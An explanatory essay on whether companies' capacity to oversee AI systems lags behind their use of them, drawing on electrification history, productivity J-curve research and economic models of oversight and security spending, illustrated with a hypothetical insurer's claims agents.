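# Does companies' capacity to oversee AI lag behind their use of it?

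## What it would mean for oversight to lag behind AI

A company that uses AI systems needs to be able to tell what they do and correct them when they go wrong. This ability, usually called oversight, requires trained people, software, written procedures and someone with the authority to switch a system off, all of which cost money. Economists and AI governance researchers have reason to ask whether firms build this ability as quickly as they adopt AI, and whether they spend enough on it.

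In January, a hypothetical home insurer gives 1,000 claims a week to AI agents, which are programs that carry out many-step tasks on their own. Ten reviewers read every decision before any money goes out. The log records each decision and the sum, but not how the agent reached them. If an agent misbehaves, staff follow a two-page procedure and call one particular engineer, who can shut it down. By December the agents settle 10,000 claims a week, but the insurer still has ten reviewers, the same log and the same engineer to call, and nine in ten decisions go out unread.

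These facts aren't enough to tell whether this insurer spends too little on oversight. Explaining why requires a few terms.

A general-purpose technology is used across the economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the sectors that use it. Electricity and computing are the standard cases, and AI looks like another. Two inputs are complements when having more of one makes the other worth more. Intangible capital means lasting productive assets without physical form, such as procedures, training and know-how. Most accounts record spending on these assets as a current cost, as if the firm had used them up within the year. In a working paper quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2019), Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson argue that general-purpose technologies need large and often unmeasured intangible investments before they produce their benefits, and that this causes the "productivity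 J-curve" in economic statistics.

### Motors on old shafts

In 1990 the economic historian Paul David compared the slow payoff from computers with the electrification of American factories. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how those factories changed. A steam-powered factory had one engine that turned long metal shafts under the ceiling. Belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts whether or not that suited the work. Manufacturers probably first used electricity to drive machinery in 1883. Early adopters typically replaced the engine with a motor and changed nothing else. At a Connecticut textile mill in 1895, a single motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms.

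Factories next adopted "group drive", with one motor and a short shaft for each cluster of machines. "Unit drive", which put a motor on every machine, finally let owners remove the shafts and arrange the machines in the order in which work passed through them. An engineering professor who summarized manufacturers' reports in 1901 found that output often rose by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and workforce. The energy savings mattered far less, since power made up only about 0.5 to 3 percent of total production costs.

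All this took decades. By Devine's figures, electric motors made up less than 5 percent of the capacity for driving factory machinery in 1899, 25 percent in 1909 and about 78 percent in 1929. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, date the big productivity gains to the 1920s. Total factor productivity in manufacturing (output relative to all measured inputs together) then grew by more than 5 percent a year, after some three decades below 1 percent. They attribute only part of this growth to electricity. Mass immigration had ended and wages had jumped, which also led employers to reorganize work.

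Owners waited partly because cheap power from regional utilities arrived only after about 1914. But David and Wright attribute the slow pace before the 1920s largely to the fact that many owners would have found it unprofitable to replace plants that still worked.

An insurer that puts AI agents into a claims procedure designed for human adjusters resembles the mill with a motor on its old shafts. David's *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000) lists what a new general-purpose technology needs around it, including workforce skills, organizational forms and regulatory frameworks, and oversight would fall under several of those headings. The comparison is limited because the mill owner who kept the shafts gave up extra output, whereas an insurer whose reviewers no longer cover the work may be refusing valid claims, which harms its customers.

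### Capacity, achievement, demand and gap

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) discusses oversight in AI companies that use AI to do their own research. It defines oversight of a process as the extent to which people understand the process and exercise informed control over it, for instance by checking AI-generated work for errors. The four quantities below come from that paper, restated to apply to any firm.

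*Oversight capacity* is a firm's ability to understand what its AI systems do and to correct them. *Oversight achieved* is the oversight the firm carries out. *Oversight demand* is the amount needed, given how much AI the firm uses, how often the AI errs and how much harm the errors do. The *oversight gap* is oversight demand minus oversight achieved.

That subtraction does not include capacity. A firm can have the people and tools but leave them idle, and Chan and colleagues name cost and negligence as possible reasons. If the insurer's managers start judging reviewers by how fast they clear the queue, oversight achieved will fall while capacity stays the same, and buying another dashboard will not help.

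The insurer's position differs from that of an AI company, which builds its own models, can retrain them, and employs people who know how they work. The insurer probably rents a model from a vendor and may see only the records that the vendor makes available. Its reviewers, who know a great deal about burst pipes, know little about language models. Part of its capacity for oversight therefore depends on another company and the terms of their contract. Chan and colleagues worry that faster AI progress will raise the stakes of each research decision, such as whether to develop the next model. For the insurer, the stakes depend instead on what it lets the agents access or change.

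The largest change concerns how much oversight is enough. Chan and colleagues look at changes in demand rather than its absolute level, because people disagree about how much speed and money to give up for safety. They propose metrics for tracking these changes. But showing that firms spend too little would also require valuing the harm that more oversight would prevent and deciding whose harm counts.

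### What a firm has to build

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for human oversight that covers hospitals and hiring departments as well as technology companies. It divides oversight into technology, personnel and organization. According to the paper, oversight works only if the person watching has the right information, notices the important signs in it and interprets them correctly. That person also needs the authority, skill and willingness to step in, and some available action that would help. Overseers who are responsible but have no power to act provide only an illusion of control.

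Sorted by the jobs a firm has to do, the ingredients look roughly like this:

| Job | Tools a firm can buy | What it has to develop |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring: watching the AI at work | Dashboards, alerts, logging software | Reviewers who recognize a bad output; agreed thresholds for stepping in |
| Audit: checking past work and the controls themselves | Storage for records, sampling and testing software | Audit protocols; knowledge of how the system tends to fail |
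| Incident response: stopping, repairing, learning | Shutdown controls, backup systems | Authority to halt the system; escalation paths; practice in using them; staff who can take over the work |

A bought dashboard is also intangible, since software has no physical form, but national accounts treat it differently from training. According to BBVA OpenMind's *Intangible Capital, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, they have counted software and large databases as assets since the mid-1990s and added research and development later, but still leave out training and organizational capital. In the United States in 2015, software and databases made up 17 percent of intangible investment, while the category that contains brands, training and organizational capital made up 45 percent. A statistician could therefore see the insurer's new monitoring software but miss the months it spent teaching people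 to use it.

The intangible assets in the right-hand column also scale differently from reviewers' time. *The Economics of Intangible Capital* (Crouzet, Eberly and colleagues, 2022) points out that an intangible has to be stored in something, such as a manual, a computer or an employee's head. Because a firm can copy it, the same asset can be used in many places at once. A good escalation procedure may cover 10,000 claims a week about as well as it covered 1,000, whereas an hour of a reviewer's time covers only the claims read in that hour. Employees' know-how is somewhere in between, since it spreads imperfectly and can be lost when they leave. These assets don't wear out like machines, but they do go out of date. For example, a checklist of the agents' typical mistakes could lose most of its value as soon as the vendor replaces the model.

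### Four claims that need separate evidence

"Oversight is lagging behind AI" can mean that oversight complements AI, that it is intangible, that it arrives late, or that firms buy too little of it. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, the single-story factory complemented the electric motor and arrived decades after it, but the factory was a tangible asset, and most owners who waited to build one were not making a mistake.

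If oversight and AI are complements, better oversight makes each additional AI agent worth more, either because the firm catches costly errors or because it can trust AI with work that would otherwise be too risky. Evidence against this would be firms with strong oversight gaining no more from extra AI than similar firms with weak oversight. The claim would also fail if AI became so reliable that overseeing it added nothing, because better AI would then replace oversight. Finding that firms with more AI also have more oversight would be only weak evidence of complementarity, because well-run firms may do more of everything. There is some evidence that intangible capital in general complements technology. BBVA OpenMind describes work by Corrado and co-authors in which the effect of intangible capital on output depends on how intensively producers use information technology. But oversight is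 a small part of intangible capital and may not be typical of it.

Oversight may not count as intangible *capital*, because reviewing today's claims leaves the firm with nothing lasting except some experience. One test is what happens when the spending stops. If oversight collapses within a week, the firm was buying a service, but if it declines over months, as people leave and checklists go out of date, the firm owned an asset. Calling oversight intangible capital would also matter much less if most of the money went on software that the statistics already count, because they would then be missing little.

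Oversight lags behind AI if companies' use of AI grows and the matching growth in their capacity to oversee it comes later. A single survey can show that few firms have a plan for AI incidents, but not whether oversight capacity is catching up. To find a lag, researchers need to track both AI use and oversight capacity over time. It would count against the claim if capacity grew alongside AI use, or ahead of it because firms held back each new use until they had procedures for it. If capacity never caught up, the gap would be a lasting shortfall rather than a lag.

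Underinvestment is the hardest to show. It means that one more unit of oversight would save more than it costs, either for the firm (private underinvestment) or for everyone affected (social underinvestment). A firm can have an oversight gap without underinvesting. If "needed" means enough oversight to catch nearly every error, a sensible firm may leave a gap, because finding the last few errors costs more than letting them through. If a firm added reviewers or audits and catching the extra errors saved less than the added oversight cost, that would count against underinvestment. David was similarly careful about personal computers. Companies had bought them without reorganizing much work around them, and he wrote that there was not yet a quantitative basis for judging whether this was a mistake, either for the companies or for society.

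### Waiting, and counting reviewers

A firm can have a good reason to let oversight lag, because it may not know yet what to watch for. Suppose the insurer expects its new agents either to misread policy exclusions or to pay the same claim twice, but can't tell which. A monitoring procedure for either mistake costs $100,000 to design and teach, so building both now costs $200,000. If the insurer waits three months, it will know which one it needs and can save $100,000, less whatever the mistakes cost in the meantime. In a small pilot they might cost $20,000, so waiting would save $80,000. With ten times as many claims they would cost $200,000, and the insurer would do better to build both procedures now.

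The argument for waiting holds only if the company learns something in the meantime. The insurer in the opening example logs decisions and sums. It might find the double payments in that log, but would probably not learn from it why an exclusion was misread. Detailed records are therefore worth keeping from the start, even when the rest of oversight can reasonably come later. The argument also doesn't apply to mistakes so serious that even one is unacceptable.

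The ratio of reviewers to claims can also mislead. Our insurer went from ten reviewers per thousand weekly claims to one, but the ratio leaves out most of the forces that Chan and colleagues say affect the gap. More output, higher stakes and fewer people to check the work widen it. AI that errs less, tools that help with review, and continuous monitoring (feasible for software agents in a way it isn't for employees) narrow it. Even with a steady ratio, the gap could grow if reviewers lost their hands-on knowledge of the work or the errors became harder to spot.

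Suppose a reviewer costs $1,500 a week, reads 100 claims in that time and catches every error in them, and each missed error costs $400. Suppose also that the agents' error rate fell from 5 percent to 0.5 percent over the year. They still make 50 wrong decisions a week, as in January, but now among 10,000 claims. If screening software picks out the 1,000 riskiest claims for the ten reviewers, and these include 45 of the 50 errors, the other five are scattered among the 9,000 unread claims. An eleventh reviewer would find one of them about every eighteen weeks, saving about $22 a week for a wage of $1,500, so the insurer is right not to hire another reviewer.

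Now suppose the error rate is still 5 percent and the insurer has no screening software. The agents make 500 wrong decisions a week, and the ten reviewers, reading claims at random, catch 50. An eleventh reviewer would catch five more, saving $2,000 at the same cost of $1,500. The insurer is underinvesting in oversight, even though its ratio of reviewers to claims is the same as before.

The second case changes if half of each $400 loss falls on claimants who never get what the insurer owes them. Economists call this an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the firm whose decision causes it. The extra reviewer now saves the insurer only $1,000 a week, which is less than the reviewer costs, so the insurer is financially better off not hiring. But the hire would still save the insurer and claimants together $500 a week more than it costs.

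## How unmeasured investment distorts productivity figures

National statistics mostly leave out the know-how that firms build up for using and overseeing AI. This omission distorts the productivity figures that economists use to judge AI's economic benefits.

An economy can grow because it has more machines and buildings, because people work more hours, or because it gets more out of the same machines and hours. Growth accounting, which goes back to the economist Robert Solow, separates these causes:

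output growth = (capital's share of income × capital growth) + (labor's share of income × labor growth) + TFP growth

Suppose output grew by 3 percent in a year. Labor receives 60 percent of income and hours rose by 1 percent, which accounts for 0.6 points of the growth. Capital receives the other 40 percent and grew by 4 percent, which accounts for 1.6 points. The remaining 0.8 points are growth in total factor productivity (TFP). Because economists calculate TFP growth by subtracting the contributions of measured inputs from output growth, it includes any measurement errors as well as improvements in technology.

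In 1987 Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) attribute this to the uncounted intangible investment that any general-purpose technology requires, and model how it distorts measured total factor productivity.

### One firm, two errors

Suppose the insurer from the claims example produces 100 units of service a year with fixed staff and equipment. In the year it adopts AI agents, it takes some people off their normal work to redesign the claims procedure and build up oversight. This reduces output by 5 units, 3 for the redesign and 2 for oversight.

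In an essay for the Economic Innovation Group (2026), Syverson compares such work to constructing an office building. If the insurer's staff had built one, accountants would have counted it as output, and the total would still be 100. Because the staff produced procedures and know-how instead, the accountants record 95, so the same people and equipment appear 5 percent less productive.

The next year everyone returns to normal work, and the new procedure lets them produce 101 units. Measured output rises by more than 6 percent with no change in measured inputs, so growth accounting attributes the whole increase to TFP. But the insurer is also using the procedure it built the year before, which the accounts did not count as an output in the first year or as an input in the second.

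In a whole economy both errors happen at once, since some firms are still building while others already use what they built. Brynjolfsson and colleagues give a simple expression for the net effect, which amounts to this:

understatement of TFP growth ≈ (uncounted investment's share of output × its growth) − (the uncounted stock's share of income × its growth)

Early on, uncounted investment might be 2 percent of output and the income from the stock it builds only 1 percent, with both growing by 30 percent a year. Official figures would then understate TFP growth by 0.3 percentage points, which is investment's share times its growth rate (0.6) minus the same product for the stock (0.3). Years later, investment might be 4 percent of output and growing by only 2 percent a year, while the stock earns 5 percent of income and grows by 6 percent. The difference is then about −0.2 points, so official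 figures overstate TFP growth. This change of sign typically happens once investment slows and the stock is large. Plotted over time, the error in official TFP growth dips below zero and then rises above it, roughly like a letter J.

This expression requires knowing what each kind of capital earns, but statisticians usually know only what labor earns and assign the rest to capital. With that shortcut, the error in the 2018 version of the model is uncounted investment's share of output times the gap between the growth rates of investment and the capital stock. The distortion therefore arises during the build-up, when the two grow at different rates. An economy could put a tenth of its output into uncounted training every year without distorting TFP growth, as long as investment and the stock grew at the same rate.

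### Reading hidden capital off share prices

To use these formulas, economists need to know the size of the unrecorded investment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer it from the stock market. A share is a claim on what a company will earn from everything it has, including assets missing from its balance sheet. If a company's recorded assets cost $10 million and investors correctly value the company at $15 million, it must have unrecorded assets worth $5 million.

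Brynjolfsson and colleagues use a regression to find out which recorded assets the hidden ones go with. It compares many companies that own different amounts of each asset and estimates how much market value goes with one more dollar of it. A coefficient of 1 means that investors value the asset at cost. The researchers interpret anything above 1 as intangibles that firms acquire along with the asset, such as the training that goes with computers, plus adjustment costs, which are the output a firm gives up while it installs something new. They count adjustment costs as a kind of intangible asset too, because a competitor would have to bear the same costs to catch up.

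In a 2020 revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied this method to nearly 270,000 yearly observations of listed US companies from 1962 to 2017. A dollar of total assets was associated with almost exactly a dollar of market value. A dollar of accumulated research and development (R&D) was associated with between $1.50 and $2.85, depending on the other variables in the regression.

They had no comparable company data for computers and software, which matter most to their result, so they relied on earlier work. Their main source was a 2002 estimate by Brynjolfsson, Hitt and Yang that each dollar of computer capital was associated with about $12 of market value. That estimate had a standard error of about $4, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from $4 to $20. They used $10 in their main calculations and also tried $5, $3 and $2, which gave smaller adjustments.

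Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the method would miss any intangibles unrelated to recorded assets. This limitation is a particular problem for measuring AI oversight. An insurer that rents its AI agents from a vendor pays a monthly bill and may have no AI asset on its books, so the method could miss its review procedures.

### How much the US accounts missed

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) report that US total factor productivity was 15.9 percent above the official level at the end of 2017, once they adjusted for intangibles connected with computer hardware and software. The first version of their paper put the gap at 22 percent. They revised the growth accounting before publication, so the size of the gap depends a good deal on method.

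The 2020 revision breaks the effect down by asset, using the $10 figure for hardware and software:

| Measured asset | Adjusted TFP level compared with the official one | Pattern of investment |
|---|---|---|
| R&D | 1.6 percent lower (end of 2017) | Fairly steady for decades |
| Computer hardware | 3.2 percent higher (end of 2016) | Fast in the 1990s, slower since |
| Software | 12.4 percent higher (start of 2017) | Still growing faster than other investment |

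R&D fits the theory well. It comes with a lot of unmeasured capital but barely distorts productivity figures, because companies have invested in it at a steady rate for a long time.

Adjusting for unmeasured investment doesn't explain why productivity growth slowed after 2004. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, official TFP growth fell from 1.63 percent a year in 1995–2004 to 0.40 percent in 2005–2017. In their adjusted figures it fell from 2.20 to 0.71 percent, which is a larger drop. The accounts had missed a lot of investment in both periods, so adding it back raised growth in both. This assumes that each dollar of measured investment came with the same amount of unmeasured investment throughout. If that amount rose after 2004, unmeasured investment might explain some of the slowdown.

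Brynjolfsson and colleagues made only a rough calculation for AI. US output grew by 0.55 percentage points a year less in 2010–2017 than in 2000–2007, a shortfall of about $107 billion in 2017. Companies' measurable investment in AI in 2016 was between $26 billion and $39 billion, so each measured dollar would have needed to come with $2.70 to $4.10 of unmeasured investment to account for the whole shortfall. They thought this plausible for 2017, given the much higher ratio for computers, but not for earlier years, when AI investment was far smaller. They concluded that AI's effect on measured productivity was small but growing. They also noted that they knew of no driverless taxis in regular service, so their estimate predates most of the AI that companies now use.

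### Is the United States unusual?

Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective*, applied the method to listed companies in France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States between 2006 and 2020. They found that official figures understated US total factor productivity (TFP) growth by as much as 1.6 percentage points in 2019, mostly because of software. The understatement was much smaller in the other four countries. Britain came closest to a complete J-curve, with its figures for organizational capital, such as management systems and ways of working, understating growth by up to 0.8 points before beginning to overstate it after 2018.

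Bounfour and colleagues suggest that firms in continental Europe and Japan have been reluctant to pay for organizational change. If so, these firms bought new technology but held back on the organizational work that goes with it, probably including oversight. But share prices don't show whether a firm never reorganized or did so without impressing investors.

The data also have weaknesses. Bounfour and colleagues did not have figures for each company's software, so they estimated it by multiplying the company's total assets by the average ratio of software to assets in its industry. Two insurers with equal total assets would therefore appear to own the same amount of software even if one had built its own systems and the other used spreadsheets. To account for software subscriptions, they applied a ratio from a Japanese survey to all five countries.

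When a country's coefficient was below 1, which would imply negative hidden investment, the researchers treated it as an anomaly and substituted the average for all five countries. Setting it to 1 instead did not change their conclusions. The substitution also doesn't explain why the United States stands out. The US coefficients were all above 1, so none were replaced, and raising coefficients elsewhere would narrow the difference. A more serious worry is that US share prices may have been high for reasons other than hidden investment.

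### What else moves share prices

A company can be worth more than its assets because it has little competition and so earns rents, which are profits beyond what a firm in a competitive market would earn. Crouzet and Eberly (2023), in *Rents and Intangible Capital*, studied why US companies' market values rose so much while their investment in physical capital stayed weak. They divided the gap into three parts: the value of intangibles, the rents on physical capital, and the rents on intangibles.

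Counting only R&D as intangible, they attribute about 15 percent of the gap after 1990 to the intangibles themselves, 25 percent to rents on them, and the remaining 60 percent or so to rents on physical capital. With a broader measure that includes organizational capital, intangibles and the rents on them account for two-thirds of the gap at listed companies by 2015.

The broader result is good evidence that intangibles matter, and Crouzet and Eberly warn against blaming market power for everything. But a method that treats all excess market value as hidden assets would also count rents from market power. A software company could seem to own a great deal of organizational know-how when its excess value actually comes from customers who can't leave.

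Share prices also depend on how a company divides its income and on what investors will pay for a given stream of profits. Greenwald, Lettau and Ludvigson (2025), in *How the Wealth Was Won*, estimate that 40 percent of the rise in US share values between 1989 and 2017 came from a shift of income to shareholders, mainly at the expense of workers. Economic growth accounted for 25 percent. The rest came from investors demanding less compensation for risk (21 percent) and from lower interest rates (14 percent), both of which can raise share prices even if no firm has trained anyone. Some of the shift away from workers could be a return on intangibles, because income from uncounted capital lowers labor's measured share.

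Optimism can also raise share prices, which makes them a less reliable measure of intangible investment. Bond and Cummins (2000), in *The Stock Market and Investment in the New Economy*, addressed the dispute over whether intangible investment explained the high market values of the time. Technology shares collapsed within months of its publication. If share prices had accurately measured know-how, American companies would have lost a large part of theirs in about two years. Brynjolfsson and colleagues similarly found that the market value associated with a dollar of R&D varied substantially from year to year, and they noted in their 2018 version that it moved with share prices in general.

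Averaging over many years reduces this problem but doesn't remove a bias that lasts for decades, such as one caused by growing market power. The evidence that uncounted investment is large is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular figure, including 15.9 percent.

### Other reasons for slow growth

A new technology might also coincide with slow productivity growth because it is less useful than people hoped. The economist Robert Gordon argues that recent inventions have improved living standards less than electricity or running water did. The economist Lawrence Summers blames insufficient demand for "secular stagnation", a long period of weak growth. Others think that official prices fail to capture better quality and free digital services, although earlier work by Syverson found this effect too small to explain the slowdown.

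Crouzet and Eberly (2021), in *Intangibles, markups, and the measurement of productivity growth*, propose that uncounted capital and market power together lower measured productivity growth. Standard growth accounting assumes that firms sell at cost. If they charge more, statisticians count the extra profit as capital income, which gives capital too much weight. Because capital has grown faster than labor, this overstates capital's contribution to growth and understates growth in total factor productivity (TFP). Uncounted intangibles add to this error if their stock grows more slowly than the measured capital stock.

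Official TFP growth fell from 1.11 percent a year before 1997 to 0.62 percent afterwards. Crouzet and Eberly find that, with both corrections, it may have fallen only to 0.95 percent. Across their estimates, the two errors together explain between one-third and two-thirds of the decline.

This is hard to reconcile with Brynjolfsson and colleagues, whose correction made the slowdown worse. The two teams divide the years differently, and they also disagree about which figures are wrong. In the J-curve model, the accounts mismeasure output growth. Crouzet and Eberly assume that output growth is measured correctly and that the errors are in capital growth and the weights.

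### Where AI is on the curve

The J-curve theory is also hard to refute while a technology is new, because slow growth would fit either hidden investment or a disappointing technology. Syverson writes in the essay for the Economic Innovation Group that persistently slow measured growth would not show that AI has no effect. With earlier technologies, productivity figures could understate growth for well over a decade. To test the theory, economists therefore need evidence of the hidden investment from sources other than the productivity figures.

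US output per hour has grown by about 2.2 percent a year since mid-2022, up from 1.5 percent in the 2010s. Syverson doubts that AI alone started this acceleration, because AI investment was still small at the time and workers were changing jobs and starting businesses at a higher rate after the pandemic. AI may be contributing by now, but Syverson thinks it is too early to say precisely where it is on the curve.

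Syverson also found that productivity growth had picked up more in the sectors that use AI most, but the relationship was weak enough to be chance. Retail was the main exception, with low AI use and a large acceleration in productivity growth. Excluding it more than doubled the correlation, though Syverson warns against dropping a sector just because it doesn't fit the pattern. The J-curve makes even a clear result difficult to interpret, because sectors that are investing heavily in AI should look worse at first. Records of individual plants can show this dip more directly than national or sector averages.

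### When the return is a loss that doesn't happen

None of these estimates separates oversight from other intangible capital, but oversight may behave differently, as the insurer's 5 units of uncounted investment illustrate. The insurer spent 3 units on redesigning claims, which brought a visible return of 1 extra unit a year. It spent the other 2 on oversight, which removes a 10 percent yearly chance of an AI failure that would cost 30 units. That saves 3 units a year on average, so the investment pays for itself in about eight months. But in nine years out of ten the failure would not have happened anyway, so measured output is the same as it would have been without the oversight.

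Suppose a rival redesigns its procedure in the same way but spends nothing on oversight. It records 97 units in the first year to the insurer's 95, and after that both record 101 unless the rival has a failure. The rival has about a 35 percent chance of getting through ten years without one, and if it does, its record will have matched or beaten the insurer's every year.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't discuss oversight, but one can infer from their model that it may cause the early dip in measured productivity without the visible rise that is supposed to follow. If the oversight also takes up 1 unit of reviewers' time every year, measured output stays 1 unit lower permanently, even though the insurer is 2 units a year better off on average.

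Averages over many firms would show some of the benefit to anyone who could compare careful insurers with careless ones. Among 1,000 careless insurers, about 100 would have a failure each year, and average output would be 98 units instead of 101. Productivity growth, however, is measured against an economy's own past. If insurers waited to build oversight until average output had fallen to 98, the recovery to 101 would count as growth, whereas preventing that fall by building oversight when they first adopted AI would not.

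Averages help less if the insurers all rent the same model, because one fault could affect all of them in one year and none of them in the other nine. Some failures, such as refusing valid claims, may not reduce measured output at all.

Oversight can still raise measured output if it lets a firm do more with AI. Suppose the insurer will trust its AI agents with large commercial claims only once it has reviewers who can catch their mistakes. If handling these claims raises output from 101 to 104 units, the statistics will include the gain, though people will probably credit it to AI. The insurer's managers have the same difficulty as the statisticians in measuring the part of oversight that only prevents losses. Its return doesn't appear in their output records, so they have to estimate how often something would have gone wrong and what it would have cost.

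## Economic models of how much oversight firms buy

Even managers who know what AI failures cost them on average must decide how much of that cost is worth preventing. Economists studied this problem in computer security long before companies used AI agents, and some newer models of AI oversight build on their answer.

### The 37 percent ceiling

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, consider a firm that wants to protect some information, such as a list of customers. The firm estimates the chance of an attack, the chance that an attack would succeed and the loss that would follow. Multiplying the three gives its expected loss. It then spends the amount that maximizes

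net benefit = reduction in expected loss − spending on protection

Each additional dollar of spending reduces the risk by less than the one before, so the firm should stop when the last dollar prevents one dollar of expected loss. Gordon and Loeb show that, for two broad classes of relationship between spending and risk, the optimal amount never exceeds about 37 percent of the expected loss and is usually well below that.

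The 37 percent is 1/e, where e is about 2.718. It can be derived from a simple case in which every dollar spent removes the same share of the remaining risk. After the firm spends z, an expected loss of L shrinks to L × e^(−kz), where k measures how well protection works. The best spending is ln(kL)/k, the point where kL × e^(−kz) = 1 and the last dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar. As a share of the original expected loss, this is ln(kL)/(kL), which can't exceed 1/e for any value of kL.

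For an insurer whose AI agents' mistakes would cost it $1 million a year on average, the formula gives these amounts:

| Share of the remaining loss that each $100,000 removes | Best spending | Expected loss that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 9 percent | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| 14 percent | about $270,000 | about $660,000 |
| 24 percent | about $370,000 | about $360,000 |
| 63 percent | about $230,000 | about $100,000 |

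Low spending can thus mean that protection works badly, or so well that the insurer needs little of it. Knowing that an insurer spends a quarter of its expected loss on oversight is not enough to tell whether it spends too little.

Gordon and Loeb also find that, under some assumptions, a firm does better to concentrate its spending on moderately vulnerable information, because highly vulnerable information is very expensive to protect.

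### Does the ceiling apply to AI oversight?

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the 37 percent result to AI agents. It concludes that a firm's budget for reviewing and controlling agents shouldn't exceed about a third of the harm it expects from their actions, and that a firm spending more is over-insuring. This conclusion is too strong, because the ceiling depends on assumptions that often don't hold for AI oversight.

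Gordon and Loeb's model assumes that even a small amount of spending reduces the risk a little, but oversight often has to be bought in large units. If our insurer's only effective option is an $800,000 monitoring system that prevents the entire $1 million expected loss, it should buy the system, even though it costs 80 percent of that loss. Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that real security spending often comes in large units and treat their smooth curve as an approximation. They also exclude catastrophic losses, because they assume a firm that cares only about averages, and a firm facing ruin would pay more than the average loss to avoid ruin.

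The model also treats the chance of an attack as fixed. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who responds to the defender's choices. The defender's best choice may then be to spend as much as the whole potential loss. An insurer could face a similar situation if people who file false claims learn which ones its agents let through.

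*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that a firm needs records of what its agents did and how far the effects spread in order to estimate the expected harm. Without those records, it can't work out what oversight is worth, so it can't tell whether it is spending too much or too little.

### When other people bear part of the loss

Suppose the agents' mistakes also cost claimants $1 million a year. If each $100,000 of oversight removes 24 percent of the remaining loss, the insurer still minimizes its own costs by spending about $370,000. Minimizing the combined costs to the insurer and claimants would take about $620,000, so the insurer spends about $250,000 too little from society's point of view.

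In *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (2015), Gordon, Loeb and colleagues extended the original model to include such harm to outsiders. The senior executives they interviewed, who decide on security spending, gave little if any weight to outsiders' losses. The executives mostly described risk in terms of expected loss, as the model assumes. But in a separate survey, firms of all kinds had trouble estimating what future breaches would cost.

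The interviews support the idea that firms ignore harm to others when deciding how much protection to buy, at least in computer security. They don't show how large the resulting underinvestment is. It would be small if a firm's own losses already justified nearly all the useful protection, or if lawsuits and fines made the firm pay for most of the harm it caused.

### When a firm can use less AI instead

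A firm worried about its AI can also respond by using less of it. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models a firm that chooses how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on protecting it from attack. Its profit is

π = (θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)] × λαθ − d

where:

- α is how widely the firm deploys AI;
- d is its current spending on protection, such as monitoring and incident response;
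- θ is how capable the AI is;
- μ is how ready the organization is to use AI, for instance because it has redesigned its workflows;
- λ is how severe the damage from a successful attack would be, which depends on how well the firm limits what its AI can reach.

The first two terms are the benefit from AI minus the growing difficulty of fitting more of it into the organization. The third term is the expected loss from attacks, which is the chance that an attack succeeds, α/(α + d), times the damage it would do, λαθ. Choi assumes that firms give more capable AI wider access to their data and more authority to act, so a successful attack does more damage. A firm that gave a better model no more access than the old one would avoid this extra damage.

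A firm can raise d within the period, but λ reflects years of work on access rules and on separating systems, so the basic model holds it fixed. The model thus assumes that these slower controls lag behind AI.

To find the firm's best choice, start with protection. For a given amount of AI, the last dollar of protection saves exactly one dollar when

λα²θ/(α + d)² = 1, so d = α(√(λθ) − 1)

Substituting this into the profit function leaves

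π = (θ + μ − 2√(λθ) + 1)α − α²/2

which is largest when

α = θ + μ − 2√(λθ) + 1

This solution is valid where λθ is at least 1 and the result is positive. Greater capability raises deployment through θ but lowers it through 2√(λθ), the combined cost of attacks and protection. When θ is smaller than λ, the cost grows faster than the benefit, so the firm uses less AI as AI improves.

With λ = 4 and μ = 4, the numbers are:

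| Capability (θ) | Deployment if there were no attacks | Best deployment (α) | Spending on protection (d) | Profit (π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 13 | 2 | 10 | 2 |

Raising capability from 1 to 4 halves deployment and cuts profit by three-quarters. Deployment returns to 2, its original level, only when capability reaches 9. A firm with the weakest model in the table would therefore reject any upgrade to a capability between 1 and 9, which Choi calls the "sandboxing trap", so weak oversight slows AI adoption in this example.

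If better access controls reduced λ from 4 to 1 for the firm with capability 4, it would deploy 5 units of AI instead of 1, and its profit would rise from 0.5 to 12.5. In this model, good access controls complement capable AI. The result is theoretical, though, and Choi notes that no existing dataset records how much authority firms give to AI systems of different capability.

In an extension, the firm can pay to reduce λ, but larger reductions cost disproportionately more. The firm stops once a further reduction would cost more than it is worth. If reductions are expensive enough, it stops while better AI still lowers deployment. Choi calls what remains "rational security debt". The extension has only one period, so it explains why a gap might last but not how quickly a firm would close it.

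### Do safety concerns already hold AI back?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that safety requirements already limit how fast AI spreads in high-stakes work. If so, companies without adequate oversight would often not use AI for that work, and the gap between use and oversight would stay smaller than one would expect from the pace of technical progress.

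This restraint works only if the people deciding on deployment recognize the danger. In Choi's model, suppose the firm with capability 4 believes that λ is 1 when it is really 4. It deploys 5 units of AI, spends 5 on protection and expects a profit of 12.5, but on average it will lose 17.5. The firm is underinvesting in oversight even by its own standards, because it has misjudged the risk.

The restraint also weakens if outsiders bear part of the damage. Suppose that for every dollar the firm loses in an attack, its customers lose 25 cents. At capability 9, the firm still deploys 2 units of AI and spends 10 on protection. The socially best choice, which also counts the customers' losses, is to deploy only about 0.6 units and spend about 3.3. The firm spends too little per unit of AI, 5 instead of about 5.7, but comparing oversight budgets alone would make it look unusually careful because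 its budget is three times the socially best amount.

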